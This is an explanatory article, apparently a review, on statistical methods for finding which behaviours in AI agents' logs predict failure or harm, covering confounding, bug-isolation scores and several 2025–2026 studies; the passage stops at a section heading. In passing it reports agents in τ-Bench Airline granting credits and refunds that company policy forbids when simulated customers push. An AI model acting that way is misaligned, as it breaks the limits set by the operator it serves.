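# Statistical methods for finding which behaviours of AI systems predict failure and harm

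## Runs, base rates and confounders

An AI system that writes software or answers customers makes many thousands of attempts at its work, and some end badly. The code does not run, the customer gets a refund that company policy forbids, or a person who came for advice leaves worse off. Most systems record each attempt, and researchers search these records for behaviours associated with the bad outcomes. They borrow methods from software debugging, where engineers compare runs of a program that crashed with runs that did not. They borrow even more from epidemiologists, who have long had to find out whether an exposure causes a disease or merely occurs in the same people. Developers hope to use the results to stop an attempt that is going wrong, or to decide what to fix in the next version. Most of the studies count failed tasks, because automatic tests can grade those easily, and few count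 harm to people.

### What a log contains

An AI agent is a language model that software allows to act. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or run a command; the software carries it out and returns the result; and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The software around the model, with its tools, prompts and stopping rules, is the scaffold. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a position paper in preprint, divide the record of such an agent into inputs, execution and outputs. An invented and much shortened example from a coding agent has all of them:

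| Part | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Input | Request to fix an export function that crashes on dates before 1970; tools for viewing files, editing and running commands; a limit of 50 steps |
| Step 1 | Agent searches for the export function and finds three files |
| Step 2 | Agent opens one of them |
| Step 3 | Agent edits the line that converts dates |
| Step 4 | Agent runs the tests; one of twelve fails |
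| Step 5 | Agent edits the same line again |
| Step 6 | Agent submits its work without running the tests again |
| Output | Grader runs its own hidden tests; two fail; the task counts as failed |

A run is the whole attempt, from request to grade. For a chatbot, a run is one conversation. The table is the run's log, which papers also call a trace, trajectory or transcript. A behaviour is something the system observably did in the run, such as submitting after an edit it had not tested. The outcome is the result that researchers try to predict. Here it is a failed task, but in other studies it is an unauthorised action or harm to a user.

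Behaviours and outcomes both need a rule that settles doubtful cases. A short program can check whether an agent ran the tests after its last edit, but judging whether it "gave in to pressure" takes a human or machine reader and a written rubric. Outcomes are less reliable than they look. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Agents' average chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task was 40.0% on the sound tasks and 20.8% on the full set. A study that looked for behaviours behind the failures on the full set would partly have explained mistakes in the benchmark.

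### Comparing failures with successes

To tell whether a behaviour is linked to failure, researchers need to compare how often it appears in failed runs and in successful ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 failed runs contain an edit that the agent never tested, but so do 80 of 100 successful runs. Untested edits are then equally common in both groups and don't distinguish failure from success. Reviewers who read only the failed logs cannot make this comparison, so Kirgis and colleagues make it the first step of any analysis that links behaviours to outcomes. It also helps check the labels. If a supposed failure mode appears more often in successful runs, the rubric may be poor, or something else may be driving the outcome.

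The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in a group of runs, whether or not the behaviour occurs. The risk ratio is the failure rate in runs with the behaviour divided by the failure rate in runs without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio makes the same comparison using odds (failures divided by successes) instead of rates. The two ratios are nearly equal when failure is rare, but the odds ratio is further from 1 when failure is common. For example, failure rates of 55% and 15% give a risk ratio of 3.7 and an odds ratio of 6.9, so reading the odds ratio as "seven times as likely" overstates the difference. Researchers still use the odds ratio because it remains valid when they choose how many failed and how many successful runs to examine, which makes the failure rates in the sample meaningless.

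Some predictors give each run a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC takes no account of the base rate, which strongly affects what share of a predictor's alarms are false. For example, a detector that flags 90% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones has an AUROC of 0.9. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, it flags 9 failures and 99 successes.

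### A worked example with two tasks

An agent attempts an easy task 100 times and a hard task 100 times. In some runs it shows a behaviour such as reading the same file twice.

| Task | Runs with the behaviour | Failed | Runs without it | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Hard | 90 | 54 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Both together | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |

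Reading the file twice does not predict failure within either task. Runs fail 10% of the time on the easy task and 60% of the time on the hard task, whether or not the agent rereads the file, so within each task the risk ratio is 1 and the AUROC is 0.5. In the bottom row, which pools the tasks, runs with the behaviour fail 3.7 times as often as runs without it, because the agent rereads files mostly on the hard task, where failure is more common. Comparing failed runs with successful ones does not remove this confounding. The behaviour appears in 55 of the 70 failed runs (79%) and 45 of the 130 successful ones (35%), which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.72.

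Task difficulty is here a confounder: it affects both the behaviour and the outcome, and so links them although neither causes the other. A formula that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised in the 1950s for studies of disease combines the tasks without mixing them up. IARC's *Dealing with confounding in the analysis*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives it for the risk ratio as

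$$RR_{MH} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, m_{0i}/N_i}{\sum_i b_i\, m_{1i}/N_i}$$

For each task *i*, *a* and *b* are the numbers of failed runs with and without the behaviour, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of all runs with and without it, and *N* is the total number of runs. The easy task adds 1 × 90/100 = 0.9 to the numerator and 9 × 10/100 = 0.9 to the denominator. The hard task adds 54 × 10/100 = 5.4 to the numerator and 6 × 90/100 = 5.4 to the denominator. The result is 6.3/6.3 = 1. A task on which every run shows the behaviour adds zero to both sums, because it has no runs without the behaviour for comparison.

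Confounding can also hide a real association. In a hypothetical example from IARC, workers exposed to a chemical have 1.52 times the lung cancer risk of unexposed workers, but the ratio is 2.0 among smokers and also among non-smokers. The crude figure is too low because only 5% of the exposed workers smoke, compared with 17% of the unexposed workers. Similarly, a damaging habit can appear harmless if an agent shows it mainly on easy tasks.

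### Task, user and deployment context

In the logs of AI systems, confounding comes mainly from the task, the user and the setting. The preprint *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of confounding by task, using two programming tasks from Django, a widely used web framework. One agent solved the easier task in nine of ten attempts and the harder task in one of ten. A predictor that ignores the run and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate reaches an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.50 within either task. The preprint splits AUROC into comparisons between runs of different tasks and comparisons between runs of the same task.

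Users differ as much as tasks do. Some tasks in τ-Bench Airline instruct the simulated customer to keep pushing for an exception to the airline's policy, and Kirgis and colleagues counted how often agents granted a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy did not allow. An analyst might find that improper refunds often come after the agent has refused the same request three times. This would not show that refusing causes refunds, because a persistent customer produces both. The agent has to refuse repeatedly, and each new demand is another chance for it to yield.

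The deployment context includes anything wrong, slow or missing in the system's environment. For example, an agent that meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out of a website, may reload the page several times and then fail. In the pooled logs, reloading will look like a cause of failure. Tool errors and time limits can mislead in the same way. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks.

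### Four statistical tools

Stratification, the method used in the two-task example, divides the runs into groups that are alike in the confounder, compares runs within each group, and then combines the results. It works only to the extent that the runs in each group are alike. If "hard" covers everything from moderately tricky tasks to nearly impossible ones, difficulty still varies within the group and still confounds the comparison. Combining the results also makes sense only if the behaviour matters about equally in every group. IARC gives a case in which the ratio is 4.0 in one group and 0.5 in the other, while the crude ratio is 2.0. An average would describe neither group, so the analyst should report the two separately. Stratifying by several confounders also quickly spreads the data too thinly, since four confounders with two, six, three and three levels require 108 separate tables.

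Matching compares each failed run with a successful run that shares the suspected confounders, most simply another attempt at the same task by the same model. Everything about the task is then equal, including features that nobody thought to measure. However, tasks that the agent always solves or always fails drop out of the analysis, and those may be the tasks that interest a developer most. Matched data also require conditional logistic regression, which compares runs only within their matched sets. The choice of what to hold fixed can even change the sign of a result. Failed coding runs are longer than successful ones within a single agent, but often shorter when different agents attempt the same task.

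Regression adjusts for many confounders at once using an equation. In logistic regression, the most common kind for yes-or-no outcomes, the logarithm of the odds of failure equals a baseline for the task, plus a coefficient β if the behaviour occurred, plus terms for whatever else the analyst has measured. The odds ratio with everything else in the equation held constant is then e^β. When there is enough data, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects version, which treats the task baselines as draws from one distribution, so that the estimate for a task with few runs also draws on data from the other tasks. Regression corrects only for what is in the equation, and IARC warns that analysts lose sight of their data when using it and should tabulate the groups first. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Not always towards the null*, that adjustment can change the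 odds ratio even when there is no confounding. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half the runs of each of two tasks, and raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% on one and from 50% to 80% on the other. The odds ratio is 4 on each task but 3.4 when the two are combined. A change in an odds ratio after adjustment is therefore weaker evidence of confounding than the same change in a risk ratio.

Runs that share a task, an agent or a user form a cluster. They resemble one another, so a hundred of them carry less information than a hundred unrelated runs. The standard correction, set out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in a cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports values of ρ from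 0.304 to 0.774 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. At those values, ten attempts at each of 50 tasks carry as much information as 63 to 134 independent runs, rather than 500. When repeated runs hardly vary, the repeats add almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a preprint on the cultural values that language models express, has 6,750 runs of 225 items, and treating them as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

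Analysts can also leave the runs as they are and widen the margins of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that adds the correlation within each cluster to the usual formula. This correction may not be enough when there is little data. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. Correlation within clusters matters most when estimating an overall failure rate. It matters less when comparing runs within the same task, because the differences between tasks cancel out.

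### Predicting, explaining and preventing

How much these corrections matter depends on how the result will be used. Someone who only wants to predict failure does not need to remove a confounder. In the two-task example, a supervisor who cannot see which task a run belongs to can infer from the repeated reading of a file that the task is probably the hard one, and may sensibly send a person to help. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, write that prediction requires a large set of inputs and outcomes, an algorithm that maps inputs to outcomes, and a measure of how well the algorithm does. Fresh runs provide the data for that measure, and the predictions hold as long as new runs come from the same mixture of tasks and users.

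Explanation here means estimating how often the runs would have failed if the system had not done what it did. Hernán and colleagues prefer the term causal inference, because a randomised trial can measure an effect that nobody can explain. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) argues that researchers often conflate explanation with prediction, although the difference affects every step of the modelling. Analysts cannot tell whether a causal estimate is right from any score computed from observational logs, so they have to bring their own knowledge of what influences what. The easiest way to see why is to reuse the table of the two tasks with different labels.

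Now suppose that the behaviour is "submitted without running the tests", that all 200 runs attempt the same task, and that nothing else distinguishes the runs that skipped the tests. The runs are divided by whether the submitted code still contains a bug, instead of by task difficulty. Of the 100 runs that skipped the tests, 90 leave a bug and 54 of those fail. Of the 100 that ran them, 10 leave a bug and 6 of those fail. Runs without a bug fail 10% of the time in both groups. The counts are the same as in the previous example, so the Mantel-Haenszel formula again gives a risk ratio of 1, but the correct answer is now the unadjusted ratio of 3.7. Skipping the tests causes failure by leaving bugs in place, so comparing runs with equally buggy code removes that effect from the result. The two examples differ because task difficulty came before the behaviour and the bug came after it, which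 the counts do not show.

Epidemiologists call a variable like the bug a mediator. Here the whole effect passes through the mediator, so adjusting for it removes the effect from the estimate entirely. When part of the effect takes other routes, adjustment can make the estimate too high or too low, as Smit and colleagues show. In their simulated data, women with more education have a 2 percentage point higher risk of breast cancer; after adjustment for smoking, which education reduces, the difference grows to 13 points. Adjustment can also make a harm look like a benefit. Among babies of low birth weight, for example, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others. Hernán and colleagues use this paradox to warn against letting an algorithm choose which variables to adjust for. The same problem arises with many variables in agent logs, such as the number of steps, the errors met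 and the tokens spent, because they all partly result from what the agent did earlier.

Evidence that a behaviour predicts failure does not show that a particular remedy will prevent it. Hernán and colleagues note that a past hospital stay predicts death among patients with heart failure, but this does not mean that keeping these patients out of hospital would save lives. *The Intervention Paradox*, a preprint by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), reports a similar gap between prediction and prevention in AI agents. They trained a small language model as a critic that forecasts from an agent's steps whether the run will fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks that it had not seen. Whenever the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several documents,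 these interventions reduced the success rate of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the variant. The success rate of another model, GLM-4.7, did not fall in the best variant and fell by about four percentage points in the worst.

They explain this with a simple formula. If a share *p* of runs would fail without help, and the intervention rescues a share *r* of those but spoils a share *d* of the runs that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*. The intervention therefore helps only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). The critic's accuracy matters only through its effect on *r* and *d*. How well the agent handles interruptions also affects them, and Vasudev and colleagues found that this mattered more in these experiments. In a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent failed 89% of the time,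 they estimated *r* at 12% and *d* at 56%, so the threshold was 82%. Because the failure rate was above that threshold, the formula predicted a gain, and over the full 202 tasks the warning message raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

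## Statistical bug isolation, from deployed software to AI agents

In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005) developed scores for finding which events in a program's failed runs were related to the failure. Researchers have since tried similar scores on AI agents. The method was meant for programs already in use, where thousands of people run the same code and a central database collects reports on each run. A failure can be a crash or anything else that a person or a test can recognise as one.

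### Predicates and sparse sampling

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a program at one point in its code, such as "this function returned a negative number". A predicate corresponds to a behaviour in an agent's log. Liblit and colleagues wrote a tool that adds three kinds of predicate to C programs. They cover which way the program went at each branch, how the number a function returns compares with zero, and how each newly assigned value compares with other variables and constants. The tool produced 857,384 predicates for Rhythmbox, a music player with 56,484 lines of code.

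Checking every predicate every time would make the program too slow for its users. So each time the program reaches a checking point, it randomly either checks or skips, typically checking 1 time in 100. Liblit and colleagues raised the rate for code that seldom runs, up to checking it every time. The report on a run uses one bit to record whether the run succeeded or failed, and one bit per predicate to record whether any check found it true. A single report misses most of what happened, but thousands of reports together show which predicates occur with failure. In their five case studies, Liblit and colleagues generated the reports by running each program on about 32,000 random inputs, so these results do not come from users' crashes.

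### Failure, Context and Increase

Let *F*(*P*) be the number of failed runs in which a check found predicate *P* true, and *S*(*P*) the number of successful ones. The first score is the failure rate among those runs:

$$\text{Failure}(P) = \frac{F(P)}{F(P)+S(P)}$$

Suppose that *P* is true in 40 failed and 10 successful runs. Failure(*P*) is then 40/50 = 0.8. This looks high, but it means little without a base rate. Liblit and colleagues take the base rate from the runs that checked *P* at all, whether it turned out true or false, and call it Context(*P*). If 60 failed and 40 successful runs reached the line and checked *P*, Context(*P*) is 60/100 = 0.6. The score that matters is the difference:

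$$\text{Increase}(P) = \text{Failure}(P) - \text{Context}(P) = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$$

A short piece of code from their paper shows why the subtraction is needed. A program looks up a pointer, a variable that should hold the address of some data. If the pointer is empty, the program sets another variable, *x*, to 0 and then tries to read the data anyway, which crashes it. Every run that reaches the line setting *x* crashes, and "*x* equals 0" is always true there. That predicate therefore has a Failure score of 1, although *x* has nothing to do with the crash. Its Context score is also 1, because every run that reaches the line fails, so its Increase is 0. The predicate "the pointer is empty", checked one line earlier, also has a Failure score of 1, but most runs that reach that line have a valid pointer and don't crash. If one run in twenty has an empty pointer and nothing else goes wrong, Context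 is 0.05 and Increase is 0.95. An engineer who looks for a high Increase therefore finds the point where the run first went wrong.

Increase is positive exactly when *P* is true in a larger share of the failed runs that checked it than of the successful ones. In the first example, the shares are 40 of 60 (67%) and 10 of 40 (25%). Increase understates how much difference *P* makes because Context includes the runs in which *P* was true. Of the 50 runs that checked *P* and found it false, 20 (40%) failed, compared with 80% of the runs in which it was true. The risk ratio is therefore 2 and the difference is 40 percentage points, twice the Increase score. In general, Increase equals this difference multiplied by the share of checking runs in which *P* was false. It is useful for ranking predicates but does not measure the size of an effect.

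Some predicates get a high Increase by luck, because few runs checked them. Liblit and colleagues keep a predicate only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase lies entirely above zero. In Rhythmbox, this left 537 of the 857,384 predicates.

### Ranking predicates and separating bugs

The predicates that survive still need an order. Liblit and colleagues tried several on Moss, a program that detects plagiarism. When they sorted by the number of failed runs, the top predicates were true in about 5,000 failed runs but also in more than 22,000 successful ones, and their Increase was only 0.007. Sorting by Increase produced predicates that were never true in a successful run, but each covered only 10 to 23 of the 5,598 failures. The final score, Importance, is the harmonic mean of Increase and a measure of how many failures the predicate covers:

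$$\text{Importance}(P) = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Increase}(P)} + \dfrac{\log \text{NumF}}{\log F(P)}}$$

NumF is the total number of failed runs. A harmonic mean is high only if both parts are high. In the first worked example, if NumF is 1,000, the coverage part is log 40/log 1000 = 0.53 and Importance is 0.29. On Moss, the predicate with the highest Importance was true in 1,585 failed runs and in no successful run.

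A program usually has several bugs, and nobody knows in advance which bug caused which failed run. As a result, predicates for the most common bug fill the top of the list. To find the other bugs, the algorithm simulates fixing the worst bug and then looking again. It takes the predicate with the highest Importance, discards every run in which that predicate was true, recalculates the scores on the remaining runs, and repeats until no runs or predicates are left. Discarding those runs removes most of the failures linked to other predicates for the same bug, so predicates for the next bug move up the list.

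To test this, Liblit and colleagues put nine known bugs into Moss. One was never triggered, and another never caused a failure on its own. The method reduced 202,998 predicates to a list of 21, and the first eight covered all seven of the other bugs, including one more than ten times rarer than the most common. In Exif, an image-processing program, the method led them to three previously unknown bugs, and finding and verifying the cause of each took under twenty minutes. Between 10 and 40 failed runs with the relevant predicate were enough to isolate a bug. But one of the Exif bugs caused only 21 failures in about 33,000 runs, so they needed 21,000 runs to find it.

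### What the Context baseline leaves in

Context is the failure rate of the runs that reached the same line. Subtracting it removes the influence of whatever determined whether a run got there, such as an earlier error, but not the influence of differences among the runs that did. Liblit and colleagues describe a confounder of this kind in many Unix programs, which take options on the command line. The more options a user sets, the more likely the program is to enter rarely used code with a bug in it. Predicates that imply a long command line therefore predict all sorts of crashes without explaining any of them. When they applied their earlier method, a form of logistic regression, to Moss, six of the ten highest-ranked predicates concerned the length of the command line. Importance and the elimination step move such predicates down the ranking, provided that the real bugs have more precise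 predictors.

Task difficulty affects agents' logs in the same way. In the earlier example of an agent that rereads files mostly on the harder of two tasks, suppose that all 200 runs reach a point where the agent could reread the file. It does so in 100 runs, and 55 of those fail. Across all 200 runs, 70 fail. Failure is 0.55, Context is 0.35 and Increase is 0.2, the same score as in the first worked example. The algorithm would report the rereading as a predictor, even though Increase is 0 within each task. Collecting more runs of the same two tasks would only narrow the confidence interval around the misleading figure.

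An agent's behaviour also isn't tied to a line of code, so the analyst has to decide which runs had an opportunity to show it. For a behaviour such as submitting an untested edit, Context should be the failure rate among runs that made an edit, since an agent that changed nothing had nothing to test.

### Rerunning a failed task

The first attempts to apply these ideas to agents use a related technique, spectrum-based fault localisation. It records which parts of the program each test ran (the spectrum) and gives a part a high score if many failed tests and few successful ones ran it. One of the standard formulas, Kulczynski2, averages the share of failed tests that ran the part and the share of failures among all tests that ran it. In the first worked example, these shares are 40 of 60 and 40 of 50, which gives a score of 0.73. None of these formulas has a Context term, so if the empty pointer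 were the program's only bug, the harmless line that sets *x* to 0 would get a perfect score of 1.

In the preprint *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique to systems in which several agents work together. Their method, FAMAS, takes one failed run and repeats the task another 20 times. A language model then breaks each log into statements of which agent did what and what state resulted, and groups statements that mean the same thing. In one example, the task was a question about a figure in a student paper from the University of Leicester. The system searched the web with a poor query, got wrong results, planned again and made much the same mistake 18 steps later. The poor query recurred in the reruns that failed, while those that succeeded used a better one. A language model that read only the original log had attributed the failure to a "file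 not found" message.

FAMAS ranks the actions of the failed run by the score

$$S = \alpha \, K_\lambda \, (1+\beta)(1+\gamma)$$

Here *K*<sub>λ</sub> is Kulczynski2 with a discount for repetition, so that a run containing the action *n* times counts as λ<sup>*n*−1</sup> instead of 1, where λ is 0.9. The factor α rises with the number of times the action occurs in the failed run under study. The factor β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that contain the action. Neither β nor γ depends on whether the runs failed, and both keep the ranking from overlooking agents that are seldom active.

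Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed logs in which three human experts had agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. FAMAS ranked the right agent first in 57.6% of the logs and the right action first in 29.4%, compared with 23.7% and 14.4% for random choice. Prompting GPT-4o to read the log identified the right action in at most 19.7% of cases, even with the correct answer to the task in the prompt, and plain Kulczynski2 reached 21.2%. FAMAS did better than the alternatives it was compared with, but its first choice of action was still wrong in about seven logs out of ten. Some of its lead may come from tuning, because the chosen λ of 0.9 lies where accuracy peaks on these same 184 logs. With no discount, FAMAS finds 46 of the decisive actions instead of 54.

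Every rerun attempts the same task, so task difficulty cannot produce the ranking. However, the method takes 105 minutes per failure on average, and 248 for the more complex systems. It also requires a task that can be run again, and some of the reruns must succeed. If all of them fail, the second share in Kulczynski2 is 1 for every action, and the formula ranks actions only by how often they recur, which favours routine steps such as planning. And when one bad search leads to several further mistakes, those mistakes will also recur in failed runs and score as high as the search. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, lists methods that could help here, including replaying a run with a deliberate change.

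*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the same group, goes back to combining tasks. It aims to improve the written instructions, called skills, that coding agents load for particular kinds of work. The system, SkillMorph, runs each task three times, adds up the counts from all tasks, and scores every action with Ochiai, another standard formula. A language model then traces the ten most suspicious actions to passages in the instructions and rewrites those passages. Adding up the counts is sensible because a fault in the instructions should show up in many tasks, while an accident of one run should not. But it also lets differences in task difficulty affect the scores again. In the two-task example, the formula gives rereading the file a score of 0.66 and not rereading it 0.18, although neither makes any difference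 within a task.

SkillMorph still did well on new tasks. On SWE-Skills-Bench, which has ten tasks for each of 49 skills, Ge and colleagues revised the instructions using five tasks per skill and tested them on the other five. The success rate rose from 75.4% to 92.2%. CAP-Evolve, an existing method that revises agents' prompts, skills and tools after diagnosing their failures, reached 89.4%. The test shows that the new instructions work better, but not that the highest-ranked actions caused the failures, since a language model that rewrites instructions based on failed runs may improve them whether or not the ranking is right.

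### Statistical rankings against reports by language models

A developer can also ask language-model agents to study a collection of logs and write up what they find, instead of scoring actions by a formula. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Scale AI, describes such a system, called IG, and compares it with statistical methods, including Liblit's. In IG, some agents read a sample of the logs and propose hypotheses. Other agents test each hypothesis on the full collection, using program code and labels from a language model, and a coordinating agent writes the report. The logs came from three benchmarks: SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit spreadsheets; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions; and APEX-Agents, which has long tasks from law, banking and consulting. The outcome in all three is task failure.

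They built four statistical baselines from the same logs. The first follows Liblit and colleagues and ranks tool calls, error messages and short word sequences by how much more often they occur in failed runs. The second, "combined statistics", tests 40 to 60 features of each log for significance, looks for groups of runs where failures concentrate, and clusters similar logs. The third uses terms from the Liblit-style ranking to pick 15 failed and 5 successful logs, then has Claude Opus 4.6 write a report from them in a single call. The fourth has the same model write up the results of the first two.

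Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the reports in pairs. The baselines won none of their 48 rounds against IG, but this is much weaker evidence than 48 independent trials would be, because both judges read the same 12 pairs of reports (four baselines on three benchmarks) in both orders. The table shows each system's win rate against all the reports in the comparison and its average score from Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 0 to 3, for explaining mechanisms, being specific and suggesting usable changes. "Claude Code with subagents" is a general coding agent that divides the work as IG does but lacks IG's special tools for handling logs.

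| Source of the report | Win rate: SpreadsheetBench / Humanity's Last Exam / APEX-Agents | Quality score: SpreadsheetBench / APEX-Agents | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 78.6% / 85.7% / 94.2% | 1.33 / 1.65 | $17 / $71 / $174 by benchmark |
| Claude Code with subagents | 75.0% / 78.6% / 88.5% | 1.32 / 1.26 | $38 |
| Statistics written up by a model | 23.2% / 19.6% / 40.4% | 0.62 / 0.56 | $0.13–0.25 |
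| Selected logs written up by a model | 14.3% / 16.1% / 26.9% | 0.50 / 0.59 | $0.23–0.28 |
| Combined statistics | 7.1% / 7.1% / 3.8% | 0.09 / 0.25 | $0.04–0.11 |
| Liblit-style ranking | 0.0% / 0.0% / 3.8% | 0.02 / 0.09 | Negligible |

The judges chose the report that they thought an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent. They were told to penalise unsupported claims, but they did not have the logs, so they could not check whether claims were true. A bare list of error messages and word sequences will lose such a comparison even if every item predicts failure. There is also direct evidence that the judges did not reward accuracy. Manglik and colleagues used a language model to find and remove claims in IG's APEX-Agents reports that the cited logs did not support. The judges preferred the original version in 13 of 16 rounds.

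Even a claim that the logs support may not be evidence about causes. One of IG's findings on Humanity's Last Exam is that 94 of the 112 wrong answers reached with Python involved a "silent computation failure", in which the code runs without errors but implements the wrong mathematical model. This finding rests on a language model's labels, which can be wrong. It also nearly restates the outcome, since code that implements the wrong mathematical model will rarely produce the right answer. The SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam collections also have only one run per task, so it is impossible to compare runs of the same task. On SpreadsheetBench, agents passed about 27% of single-cell tasks and 76% of whole-sheet tasks. Anything an agent does mainly on single-cell tasks will therefore look like a cause of failure, in both IG's analysis and the statistical ones.

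Manglik and colleagues regard a trial with software engineers as their main test. Twelve engineers had an hour and a half to improve a SpreadsheetBench agent, six with IG's report and six with one from Claude Code with subagents. The unmodified agent passed 27.0% of held-out tasks. The average rose to 57.4% with IG's report and to 43.2% with the other. On APEX-Agents, with eight engineers in each group, the average was 20.5% with IG's report and 18.4% with the other, against 19.4% for the unmodified agent. These figures are better evidence of usefulness than the judges' preferences, although everyone in a group worked from the same report. No engineer received a statistical report, so the study doesn't show whether a ranking that costs a few cents would have helped nearly as much.

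### Testing sixty behaviours at once

Every method in this section examines many candidates and reports the best, and some candidates will look good by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 60 behaviours, about the number of features in the combined-statistics baseline, at the 5% significance level, and none is related to failure. On average, 3 will still be significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

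Liblit's filter has the same problem on a larger scale. A 95% interval lies above zero by chance for about 2.5% of useless predicates, which could be more than 21,000 predicates for Rhythmbox. Only 537 passed, presumably because most of the rest were always true or always false where the program checked them, which makes their Increase exactly zero. An engineer can then read the code around each of the 537 to see whether it contains a bug. An engineer can't do this with agents' logs, so the statistics have to be stricter.

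The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 behaviours, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05/60 = 0.00083, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/60, and accepts that one and all those before it. If the tenth smallest p-value is below 0.0083, at least ten behaviours pass. Manglik and colleagues corrected for multiple testing in their combined-statistics baseline but do not name the method. Both corrections assume that the individual p-values are right, so the analyst must first allow for clustering.

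A stricter significance level requires more data. If runs fail 40% of the time with a behaviour and 30% without it, an analyst needs about 350 independent runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At the Bonferroni level, the analyst needs about 790 of each kind.

Another safeguard is to look for behaviours in one set of runs and confirm them in another. If 3 of 60 behaviours that don't predict failure pass the first test, each has a 1 in 20 chance of also passing a fresh test at the 5% level. The fresh runs also give a fairer estimate of the size of the association, because chance tends to have inflated the scores of behaviours picked for scoring high. The two sets should not share tasks, or a quirk of one task can appear in both and be mistaken for confirmation. SkillMorph's evaluation keeps the tasks apart. IG does not, because its agents test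 each hypothesis on all the logs, including the sample it came from.

A further experiment by Manglik and colleagues shows how much the choice of runs can matter. A coding agent repeatedly revised an APEX-Agents system using IG's reports. The revision that scored best on the 144 test tasks solved 42 of them, compared with an average of 30.8 for the unmodified system. The researchers describe this 42 as an upper bound. The revision they chose using separate validation tasks solved 28 of the same 144.

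Fresh runs help rule out chance findings but not confounding. If an agent rereads files mostly on hard tasks, it will do the same on new hard tasks, so rereading can still predict failure even if the difficulty of the task explains both. The confirmation set needs several runs of each task so that the analyst can repeat the comparison among runs of the same task.

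## Coding agents: why longer runs look like failing runs

Failed runs of coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that failed runs were 12% to 82% longer, depending on the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) reproduced this finding in their preprint *Beyond Resolution Rates*, but found the opposite when they changed what they held fixed. A run's length alone may therefore not be a good reason for a developer to stop it.

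The study uses 9,374 runs from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. In each run, an agent receives a bug report and the project's code, then edits the code. The outcome studied is task failure, which means that the edited code doesn't pass the benchmark's tests. The 19 agents combine eight scaffolds with 14 language models. Each agent attempted every task once, though some runs are missing for three of them. The share of tasks solved ranged from 15.1% for Claude 3 Opus in the SWE-agent scaffold to 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Sonar's scaffold.

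### Thirteen symbols for a run

The length of a run is its number of steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção label each step with one of 13 symbols to describe what the agent did. Fixed text-matching rules choose the symbol based on both the agent's action and its result, so an edit that breaks the code gets a different symbol from one that doesn't.

| Group | Steps that have their own symbol |
|---|---|
| Reading | Browsing a whole file; reading a chosen part of a file; searching |
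| Editing | Clean edit; edit followed by a syntax error; edit followed by an import error; further edit to a file already edited |
| Checking | Test run that passes; test run with a failing test; test run that stops with a runtime error; script that reproduces the bug |
| Other | Setting up the environment; anything else, such as submitting |

The invented run with the date bug would become search, browse, clean edit, failing test, further edit, other.

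Length alone doesn't explain why one SWE-agent run on a Django task succeeded and another failed. The agent took 37 actions with Claude 4 Sonnet and 36 with GPT-4. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, caused 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

### Fixing the agent, then fixing the task

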